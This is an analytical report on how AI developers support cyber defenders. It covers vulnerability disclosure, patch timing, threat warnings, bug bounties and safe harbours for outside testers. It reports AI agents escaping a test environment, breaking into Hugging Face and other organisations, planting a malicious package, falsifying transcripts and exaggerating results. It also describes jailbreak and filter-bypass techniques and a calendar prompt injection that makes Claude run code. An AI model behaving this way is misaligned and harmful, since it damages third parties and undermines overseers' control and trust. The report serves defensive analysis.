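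The service does not help the projects in most trouble. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes it as built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the company's shortage of reviewers as the reason for the service. Unreviewed reports therefore shift the work of checking from security firms that Anthropic hires to maintainers who may be unpaid. For a well-staffed project like OpenSSL, faster warnings are worth the extra work. A lone volunteer would do better to stay with reviewed reports. Projects that join can pause the scans or leave.

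Anthropic also sends all its findings to maintainers who ask for them in bulk. This gets the information to the right people quickly, but the findings include many duplicates, so Anthropic should at least compare them with each other first. This check needs no human expert, and a model could do most of it.

A proposed patch saves the maintainer more work than a longer report. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, the company includes a candidate patch when its tools produce one, labels where it came from and offers to help turn it into a finished fix. The maintainer still has to check that the patch fixes the underlying flaw, not just one way of triggering it. For example, a patch that rejects one malformed image may still let another trigger the same error. The AI developer can do some of this checking before sending the patch, by rerunning the exploit, trying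 variations of it and running the project's own tests. OpenAI's automated Linux run shows that a developer can do this cheaply and at scale. But the patches protect users only after the kernel's maintainers accept them.

Some projects have nobody to accept a patch. Anthropic says it supports two coordinated repair efforts, Akrites and Gold Eagle, and gives credits to organisations that help maintainers. Joint efforts make sense because many projects share the same faulty code or kind of mistake, so an engineer who has fixed it once can fix the next case faster. These efforts can also lend a project a reviewer whom its maintainers already trust. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't count fixes from these efforts separately, so their contribution is hard to judge.

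The simplest remedy is to send fewer, better reports. Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source software, which has reported 120 findings in 15 projects after checking each one. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is describing his own work, and 120 findings are easier to manage than 5,000. Still, his result suggests maintainers act on reports that come at a steady pace with proof attached. Anthropic already promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

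### Does the head start reduce attacks?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards. If so, attackers could get such a model some time between December 2026 and June 2027, and defenders would need to find flaws, write patches and install them before then.

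Anthropic reported in May that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. The true average must be longer, because this one leaves out flaws that are still open. Installing patches is slower. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. If that is roughly the time between a patch's release and its installation, the dates are as follows.

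| Anthropic reports the flaw | Maintainer takes | Patch comes out | Typical user has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2026 | Two weeks | 16 June | Mid-September |
| 2 June 2026 | 90 days | 31 August | End of November |
| 2 November 2026 | Two weeks | 16 November | Mid-February 2027 |
| 2 November 2026 | 90 days | 31 January 2027 | End of April 2027 |

A flaw that Anthropic reported in June could be fixed on most machines before the earliest date in its forecast, but only barely if the maintainer took the full 90 days. A flaw it reported in November won't be fixed on most machines by then, even if the maintainer works quickly. The 30,000 unreported candidates are even further behind. These are typical timelines, and many users take longer, including the hospitals and water utilities that can't easily restart their equipment.

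Anthropic's forecast may have been too optimistic. OpenAI had a model at its own "Critical" level by September, three months after the forecast. OpenAI restricts what the public can do with that model, so it matters more to defenders when an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI's last comparison put open models about five months behind closed ones, though AISI cautioned against applying that gap to Mythos.

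Patches also create danger during those three months, because attackers can use a model to turn them into exploits. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that the time between a patch and a working exploit is shrinking. It advises defenders to fix everything on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities immediately, and to prioritize the rest by EPSS, a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will use a given flaw within 30 days. Anthropic's new policy is to publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, about two months before the typical user in Moody's figures has installed it. Withholding the details for longer would help less than it once did, because attackers with a good model can learn much of the same information from the patch.

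So a large programme of finding and patching flaws could cause some attacks as well as prevent others. There is little evidence on how often attackers exploit these flaws. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and attackers had used two of the 442. One was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and let strangers read a site's database.

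VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders patched the flaws in time, or that attackers haven't exploited them yet. Most software flaws are never used in an attack, so a fair test would compare the flaws Anthropic's models found with others of the same age and severity in similar software. Mosk made a similar comparison for large firms and found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited.

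The NCSC found that recent AI-driven attacks used no new vulnerabilities, which is a more serious problem for the strategy of finding flaws. If attackers succeed using flaws that already have patches, finding thousands more flaws will not stop them in the near term. It may still prevent much worse attacks later, when criminals can search for new flaws as cheaply as Anthropic does now. But in the winter of 2026, a developer would probably prevent more harm by helping a utility install last year's patches than by finding another thousand flaws in open-source code. Anthropic seems to agree in part, since it said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and installing the patches.

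### Flaws that no vendor can patch

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected. The Record reported that Britain's NCSC, briefed by the US, had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. The *Financial Times* reported that the discovery doesn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

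Ordinary disclosure policies don't fit this case. The mistake in OpenBSD was in one project's code, so one maintainer could remove it with a few lines. A cryptographic algorithm is a published method that thousands of companies build into browsers, bank cards, door locks and satellites. If the method is weak, even code that implements it correctly is weak. Every product has to switch to another method, and two machines can use the new one only if both support it. Some chips have the old method built in and will need replacing. Switching also doesn't protect encrypted messages that someone copied beforehand and can decrypt once the attack is practical.

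Anthropic's policy allows for some of this, because the company agrees a separate timetable when a fix requires changing an internet standard. But there is no single vendor to agree it with. In July, Anthropic could publish its attack on the HAWK signature scheme in full because no system in use depended on HAWK. But publishing the December methods would give attackers a tool against systems that will take years to replace.

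Withholding the algorithm's name also makes it harder for defenders to prepare. A hospital's security team, for example, can't tell whether the weakness affects its patient records, its door passes or nothing it owns, so it can't decide what to replace first. Naming the algorithm without the method would help that team, but every rival laboratory would also learn where to point its models. The two companies found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could soon do the same, so secrecy is less useful and an early warning is more urgent.

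For now, defenders can prepare without knowing the details. They can list where they use older cryptography, ask suppliers when they will support the post-quantum standards, and start with data that must stay secret for decades. Anthropic's *Security* news page has a joint statement on this transition dated 2 December, the same day the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed it up. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Both have large engineering teams and mostly modern systems, and they know which algorithms are weak. A water utility with 20-year-old pump controllers has none of these advantages and will need far longer.

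## What do developers tell defenders about attacks, and how do they help during one?

The cryptography announcement was a general warning about a danger that the companies say isn't immediate. An organisation that is being broken into needs a warning within hours, and developers can sometimes give one because some attackers plan and run their break-ins through the developers' models.

### What a developer can see

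When an attacker uses a hosted model, the developer's records can show the attacker's instructions, the model's replies and whatever the attacker's tools send back, such as a list of machines on the victim's network. The victim sees only what reaches its own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, a group whose methods fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, scouting and live operations. A ministry that appeared only in the plans could have learned it was a target before anyone broke in.

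The records can also help a victim work out what it has lost before it decides whether to pay a ransom. In a case Anthropic (2025) published that August, a criminal used Claude to decide which data to steal and how to word the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

A developer can't see what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own machines, and it sees only part of an attack that uses several companies' models. The hacker in Addis Ababa used both Claude and GPT-5.2, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had the whole record. Google also sees the victims' side of some attacks, because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins for clients.

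The records can also be wrong. Anthropic found that Claude, while working for attackers, often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A developer that believed such a claim could send a company's staff looking for a break-in that never happened.

### From a flagged account to a warning

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing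 the findings and approving the attack.

The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic's safeguards eventually flagged the activity because it went on for so long.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and worked with the authorities. Banning an account stops the attacker from using it, but also alerts the attacker, who may return through an account that investigators haven't linked to the group. Waiting would have let Anthropic learn more about the operation, but the attacker could have kept using the accounts against victims.

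Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate". It doesn't say how many of the 30 it contacted or how quickly. The public report came out in November, about two months after Anthropic detected the attack, and the September 2026 report includes activity from as early as December 2025. Defenders can learn about new methods from reports this late, but only a private warning can help them during the attack.

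Even ten days is slow compared with recent attacks. The September report describes attacks by affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. A developer that finishes its investigation before warning anyone will usually be too late to help victims like these. It would do better to send a short, unconfirmed warning within hours and correct it later, since a false alarm normally does the recipient much less harm than a missed break-in.

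Some attackers use stolen API keys, so the account holder may also be a victim. A hacktivist who targeted European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic then has to warn both the key's owner and the targets. The owner should be easier to reach, because Anthropic already has its customers' contact details.

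### What makes a report usable

A security operations center (SOC) can act fastest on indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an attacker's internet addresses, website names and file hashes. Staff can search their logs for these in minutes. They can also use descriptions of the attacker's methods to write detection rules, and dates to decide which logs to search.

The November 2025 report described methods in general terms but gave no addresses, website names or hashes. Researchers demanded technical indicators to check the link to China and the 80–90% estimate, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Says It Disrupted AI-Run Espionage Campaign Targeting 30 Organizations*. Their criticism was fair, because outsiders couldn't test either claim and a SOC couldn't search for the group. The attackers' addresses would have been more useful than file hashes, which might not have helped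 much because the attackers relied mostly on open-source testing tools that honest testers also use.

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses much of this criticism. It has sections on indicators of compromise, including attackers' internet addresses and the Telegram groups they used. It also names several pieces of malware and a website that imitated the French national police. It describes victims only by type, such as an airline or an energy company, which protects them without making the indicators less useful.

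However, indicators may now go out of date faster. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it, so a published hash would work only until the next rebuild. Methods are harder to change. The same group kept its access by registering its own devices in victims' systems, and a SOC can watch for unfamiliar devices whatever malware the attacker uses. Developers should therefore share addresses and hashes privately as soon as they have them, and save the longer account of methods for the public report.

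Developers may also have records of flaws that attackers have discovered. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment and security software. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic's account doesn't name the products and says only that the company generally shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The products' makers most need to be warned, because an attacker already knows about the flaws. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows seven days to fix a flaw that attackers already use, and the company could treat these flaws as equally urgent.

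### Who passes the warnings on

Contacting the victim directly is quickest if the developer knows whom to call. But a single attack can affect many organizations. One ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. In such a case, a developer may have to tell the software company and rely on it to warn its customers.

A government agency can reach organisations that would ignore an email from a stranger, and can combine a developer's warning with its own intelligence. In its April 2026 action plan, OpenAI proposed that the government lead a "real-time coordination hub" where AI companies and cloud providers could share information about threats. The clearinghouse in the June executive order deals with vulnerabilities and patches, so it isn't clear that it would serve this purpose. Sector groups such as MS-ISAC suit warnings about threats to many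 similar organisations, such as a new method of attacking water utilities.

OpenAI also wants developers to share signs of misuse with each other through the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) or a similar group. If Anthropic banned an attacker and shared those signs, OpenAI could look for the same person on ChatGPT. There is little public evidence of how fast these channels work or how many victims they reach. Anthropic's reports mention sharing with partners and authorities but don't give the number of warnings or how long they took.

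Privacy is one reason to share slowly. Records of an attack may contain victims' stolen data and, if the attacker used a stolen key, an innocent customer's prompts. Developers can avoid most of this problem by sending only addresses, hashes and methods. Legal caution is harder to avoid. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that break-ins Anthropic's models carried out during tests affect the timing of notifications and later court proceedings, among other matters. Lawyers may want to check a warning that could become evidence, especially when the developer has an interest in hiding its own mistake. Competition can also discourage sharing, because a threat report publicizes the fact that a company's model helped criminals, and disclosing detection methods may help rivals.

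### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software, with some safeguards switched off, when agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

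The timeline below comes from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's first statement.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unexpected activity by test agents. They decide not to stop the test. | |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server. They take it offline, report a flaw to the software's maker and resume cyber tests. | |
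| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the attack on Hugging Face. | Agents break into its live systems over a weekend. Its monitoring detects the break-in that week. |
| 16 July | | It announces the break-in, says it has told law enforcement and advises users to replace their access tokens. |
| 17 July | It contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. | |
| 19 July | An alert about its own systems leads staff back to the test, and they begin shutting it down. | |
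| 20 July | It finds Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company. | It replies that it has already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server appears in its own investigation. |
| 21 July | It announces that its models were responsible. | |

Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the break-in, so the dates on OpenAI's side come mainly from its own account. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI did find the activity in its own systems, but it needed Hugging Face's help to connect that activity to Hugging Face. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, places OpenAI's realisation at the point when Hugging Face replied that the credentials no longer worked.

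### Help during and after the attack

Hugging Face had contained the attack and begun its analysis by the time OpenAI called, but it didn't know who the attacker was until OpenAI told it. The two companies then investigated together, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and said it would notify the services' owners. Two of those accounts weren't used to break into Hugging Face, so the owners of those two services depended on OpenAI to find the activity in its own records.

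A few days earlier, commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse its log of the attack because the requests contained real attack commands. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

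Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers this kind of work, but the target for a decision is two days, longer than Hugging Face's analysis took. A small hospital is less likely than Hugging Face to have the hardware to run a large open-weight model. The August 2026 open letter called on developers to help in major incidents, and an emergency line would be a cheap way to do that. An existing customer could call it, prove its identity and get temporary access within an hour.

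Other defenders waited longer for OpenAI's details. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding them. OpenAI released some of the details four days later and published its technical report on 26 August, more than five weeks after admitting responsibility. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that Hugging Face's shorter account from July included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report was almost all text and left out the prompt it had given the agents.

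OpenAI had reason to take some time, because early explanations can be wrong. It first said the models broke in to steal test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The difference matters to a victim trying to work out which files the attacker targeted. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked. A developer should therefore share what it knows early, say which parts are uncertain, and compare its records with the victim's logs.

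### What a duty to warn requires

OpenAI couldn't warn Hugging Face about an attack it hadn't noticed, so a duty to warn does little good unless the developer also watches its own agents. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, and more signs followed on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI accepts that some of these early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". When a test agent breaks its limits, the developer should check at once whether it has also entered anyone else's systems.

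Developers should also search their records when a victim announces an attack by AI agents. On 17 July, OpenAI asked about its own data. If the two companies had compared server names that day, they might have found the connection three days sooner. The agents kept running in the meantime, and on 19 July they broke further into OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it found the credentials and before it knew that its agents were behind the break-in. Warning Hugging Face at that point was sensible, because a company that finds someone else's stolen credentials doesn't need to know how they were stolen before telling the owner.

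Warnings matter even more when the victim has not noticed the attack. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber tests. According to CTV News, by the next day it had found cases dating back to April in which Claude models had entered three organisations' systems. In one, a model put a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 systems that the model had no information about downloaded it. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that, according to Anthropic, none had detected the break-ins, though the company was still trying to reach one.

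Anthropic had the evidence in its records for up to three months before anyone looked. It finished finding all three cases on a Friday and sent the notices the following Monday. OpenAI's new response plan will specify who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but its published outline sets no deadline. A reasonable limit would be 24 hours from the first good evidence that a developer's agent has entered someone else's system. The limit would also apply at weekends, which is when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

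## What do researchers who test AI companies' own systems need?

OpenAI's staff overlooked warning signs for weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, which is one reason outsiders should test AI companies' systems too. Outside researchers need permission to test, an account that stays open, someone who will act on their reports, and the right to publish. Developers offer much of this to people who find ordinary software flaws, but less to those who find flaws in how a model behaves.

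### How this differs from ordinary bug hunting

OpenBSD's maintainers fixed their 27-year-old flaw by adding one check to the code, but a jailbreak has no faulty line to correct. The developer can retrain the model or tighten its filters, but either change may block legitimate requests more often, and the same trick may still work when reworded. People can also disagree about whether an answer was harmful, since an explanation of how a worm spreads could help a student or an attacker.

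A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so test results vary. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of planted text hijacking a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but less reliable attacks can still be dangerous. If an attack works 10% of the time and a criminal emails it to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, it will hijack about 100 agents. The rule is also hard to apply to a short test, because an attack that works exactly half of the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding in fewer than five of ten attempts.

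The same type of flaw may affect several companies' products. In January 2026, the security firm Miggo described how a Google Calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini leak private data. A month later, another firm, LayerX, reported a similar problem in Claude, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*. A bug bounty normally covers only one company's products, so other companies may not hear about a flaw unless the researcher also contacts them.

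Testing can also look like misuse. To check whether Claude will write ransomware, a researcher has to ask for ransomware, perhaps hundreds of times in different words, and Anthropic's monitoring looks for this pattern. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. A ban also stops any other projects for which the researcher uses the same account.

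### Lawsuits and prosecution

In the United States, a developer could try to sue a researcher under two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without permission or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted work. It isn't clear how either law applies to someone who only types prompts, but researchers have some reason to worry. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

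Researchers could also face criminal charges. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this research as testing for security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a model will give instructions for making a weapon. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, asked the department to clarify this. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

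### What a safe harbour covers

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with a legal and a technical part. In the legal part, the developer agrees to treat the research as authorised, make no claim under the copyright act and waive any terms of service that forbid the tests. The developer also agrees to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues. In the technical part, the developer tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, and offers an appeal if it does. In return, researchers test only the systems the rules allow, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

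A company can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Some outputs, particularly images, are illegal to produce in some countries even as a test. A safe harbour also binds only the company that grants it. If a researcher tests Claude through its connection to another company's email service, a safe harbour from Anthropic doesn't bind the email company.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, as the hacker in Addis Ababa did. This is manageable in lawsuits because legal protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Bans are harder because the developer has to decide whether to stop a suspicious account before it knows who is behind it. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits vet researchers in advance and give them API keys. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse of its keys. This would suit cyber research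 well because the developer would not have to judge a tester's honesty from the prompts.

Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside testers.

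In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action against researchers, grant them limited exemptions from terms of service and support them if others bring claims against them. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account bans, which are probably a more common problem than lawsuits.

Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne but doesn't appear to have adopted this standard. In May 2026 it closed an older reporting programme and sent researchers to a new public bug bounty. Anthropic (2026) had listed the older programme as covered by HackerOne's safe harbour for security research, but the new programme's entry that month left the fields for both the security and the AI safe harbour blank. Anthropic does promise not to sue over good-faith research, but decides "in our sole determination" whether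 research qualifies. Under HackerOne's standard, companies and researchers who disagree about this should look to common practice in security research. Longpre and colleagues considered the most important condition of a legal safe harbour to be that companies don't have sole discretion. A company that did could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrass it.

### What the bounties pay for

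OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty in November 2026. The bounty pays up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI's separate safety bounty, launched in March, offered up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Anthropic also has two programmes, one of which pays for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prompts (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*).

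| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Safety problems that aren't security vulnerabilities | $172,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways round account bans | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns | $7,500 at launch |
| Anthropic, security | Vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful answers and false statements | Not stated in its policy |
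| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Software flaws and narrow jailbreaks | $35,000 |

Google also had a security bounty by 2024. But Stanford HAI found in 2025 that the developers' policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude to look for threats to US national security.

For defenders, the most worrying gap in bounty coverage is cyber jailbreaks, like the one that led to Fable's withdrawal in June. Anthropic has no standing bounty for a researcher who gets Claude to write ransomware. It asks for such reports by email and occasionally runs targeted bounty rounds that might cover them. Both companies could add a permanent cyber category and test it safely, for example by paying anyone who gets a public model to write an exploit for a program created only for the contest.

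Anthropic and OpenAI both want proof with a report. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written reports that are false or theoretical, while OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports. Asking for proof is reasonable given curl's experience with false alarms, but independent researchers mostly have to produce it without the companies' best models for writing exploits.

Restrictions on publication are a bigger problem. Under its security bounty rules, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have written confirmation from the company, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. From January 2027, Anthropic will give open-source maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details. It would be fairer for Anthropic to accept the same deadline for flaws in its own systems, with extra time for fixes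 that require retraining a model.

Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they take part, but they need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak could still help someone make a biological weapon, but it makes much less sense once the jailbreak no longer works. The agreement also appears to prevent participants from warning OpenAI that the same technique works on ChatGPT. Anthropic's security bounty is better in this respect, because the company promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to others.

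### When a calendar entry can run code

In February 2026, LayerX and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic had to fix a weakness in Claude's desktop extensions. These extensions connect Claude to other software, and some let it run commands on the user's computer. They have the same permissions as an ordinary program, unlike browser extensions, which run in a restricted environment.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack in which the attacker puts an event called "Task Management" in the victim's Google Calendar, with instructions to download some code and run it. The victim later asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude reads the event, passes the instructions to an extension that can run commands, and runs the attacker's code without asking for confirmation. LayerX gave the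 vulnerability the maximum severity score of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions.

LayerX calls this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a file or click a link. It argues that Claude should never pass calendar text to a tool that can run code unless the user has knowingly agreed at least once. Anthropic declined to fix the problem. According to AI Power Ranking, the company said it "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the attacks the product is designed to withstand. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't dispute the facts. The disagreement was over whether AI companies should ship secure products or customers should choose secure settings.

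Anthropic reasonably argues that users take on some risk when they install a tool that runs commands. The attack needs both a calendar connection and such a tool, so it probably threatens fewer people than LayerX's figure of 10,000 users suggests. An assistant that asks for confirmation at every step also isn't much use, and The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* presents the case as a conflict between security and usefulness.

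Still, LayerX has the better argument. Someone who lets Claude run commands hasn't agreed to let anyone who can send them a calendar invitation do the same. Claude should have stopped under David C's rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it reads. It could have asked for confirmation only when outside text led to a command, so most requests would go uninterrupted. OpenAI's safety bounty covers this kind of attack on its own agents.

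Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 took a similar position on another product, Claude Code, which has a mode that lets it edit files without asking. Other software may then run those files, and Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. But it accepts reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, and in May it was working on a broader fix for them. The calendar attack doesn't fall into this category because it involved no permission prompt.

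### Invited and independent testing

Developers also choose some testers and give them much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions of its models without safeguards, early versions of its filters and internal documents about known weaknesses. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model first, then adapt it to get past each layer of protection.

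They could also see the scores the filters gave each attempt. An independent tester usually sees only a refusal and may not know whether the model or a filter caused it. A tester who sees that a new wording lowered the filter's score from 0.95 to 0.80, for example, knows they are getting closer to bypassing the filter, even though it still blocks the attempt.

With this access, the institutes found that they could get a request past an early filter by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed it. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing that one attack. OpenAI later gave both institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate its cyber abilities and safeguards, according to SecurityBrief UK.

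In November 2026, OpenAI announced that two security firms would help test its systems. On 2 November, it said that researchers from Cathedral would work with OpenAI staff and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. Four days later, it announced that Hacktron would examine the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The calendar attack on Claude shows why such connections need testing.

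The drawback of invited testing is that the developer can control who takes part and what they test. OpenAI, for example, chooses which members of its network of outside red teamers get each job. CyberScoop reports that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes.

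Independent testers have less access, but they bring a wider range of ideas and can investigate questions a developer would prefer to avoid. Anthropic says public bounties attract many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks. Independent testers can also go public when a developer won't act, as LayerX did. A member of Anthropic's jailbreak programme would need the company's consent first.

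## Where do developers' interests conflict with defenders' interests?

Anthropic has a conflict of interest when a tester needs its consent to describe a jailbreak. The company has to decide fairly, but it gains by refusing because the jailbreak would embarrass it. This gives defenders a reason to want someone else to check the decision, though it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

### Selling protection from their own products

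Stronger models make attacks easier, which gives organisations a reason to buy the defences that the same developers sell. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of exploiting this with Mythos. He compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. In fact, Anthropic was giving Glasswing participants $100 million in credits, not charging them that amount. Altman also admitted that some of the safety concerns were real. OpenAI has the same conflict, because it sells Daybreak to defenders who have to worry about models like its own.

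The alarm has mostly been justified. Tom's Hardware saw "a lot of fearful marketing" around Mythos but called the model "genuinely very good" at finding flaws in old code, and AISI's tests support that. Developers' positions on liability for harm done by their models are better evidence of the conflict. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. (The column's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) A company with that protection could make money from the fear of attacks while being liable for few of them.

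Developers can reply that the danger is a by-product of general improvements in their models. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from such improvements, not from special cyber training. Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping that model from the public. These are good reasons to think developers don't create the danger on purpose, but they still profit from it.

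One remedy is to make developers liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. They would probably respond by tightening their filters, so defenders would get more refusals. A remedy with a smaller drawback is for a public body such as AISI to publish what a model can do before its developer advertises a defence against those capabilities. That might delay a release by a few weeks.

### Choosing among competitors

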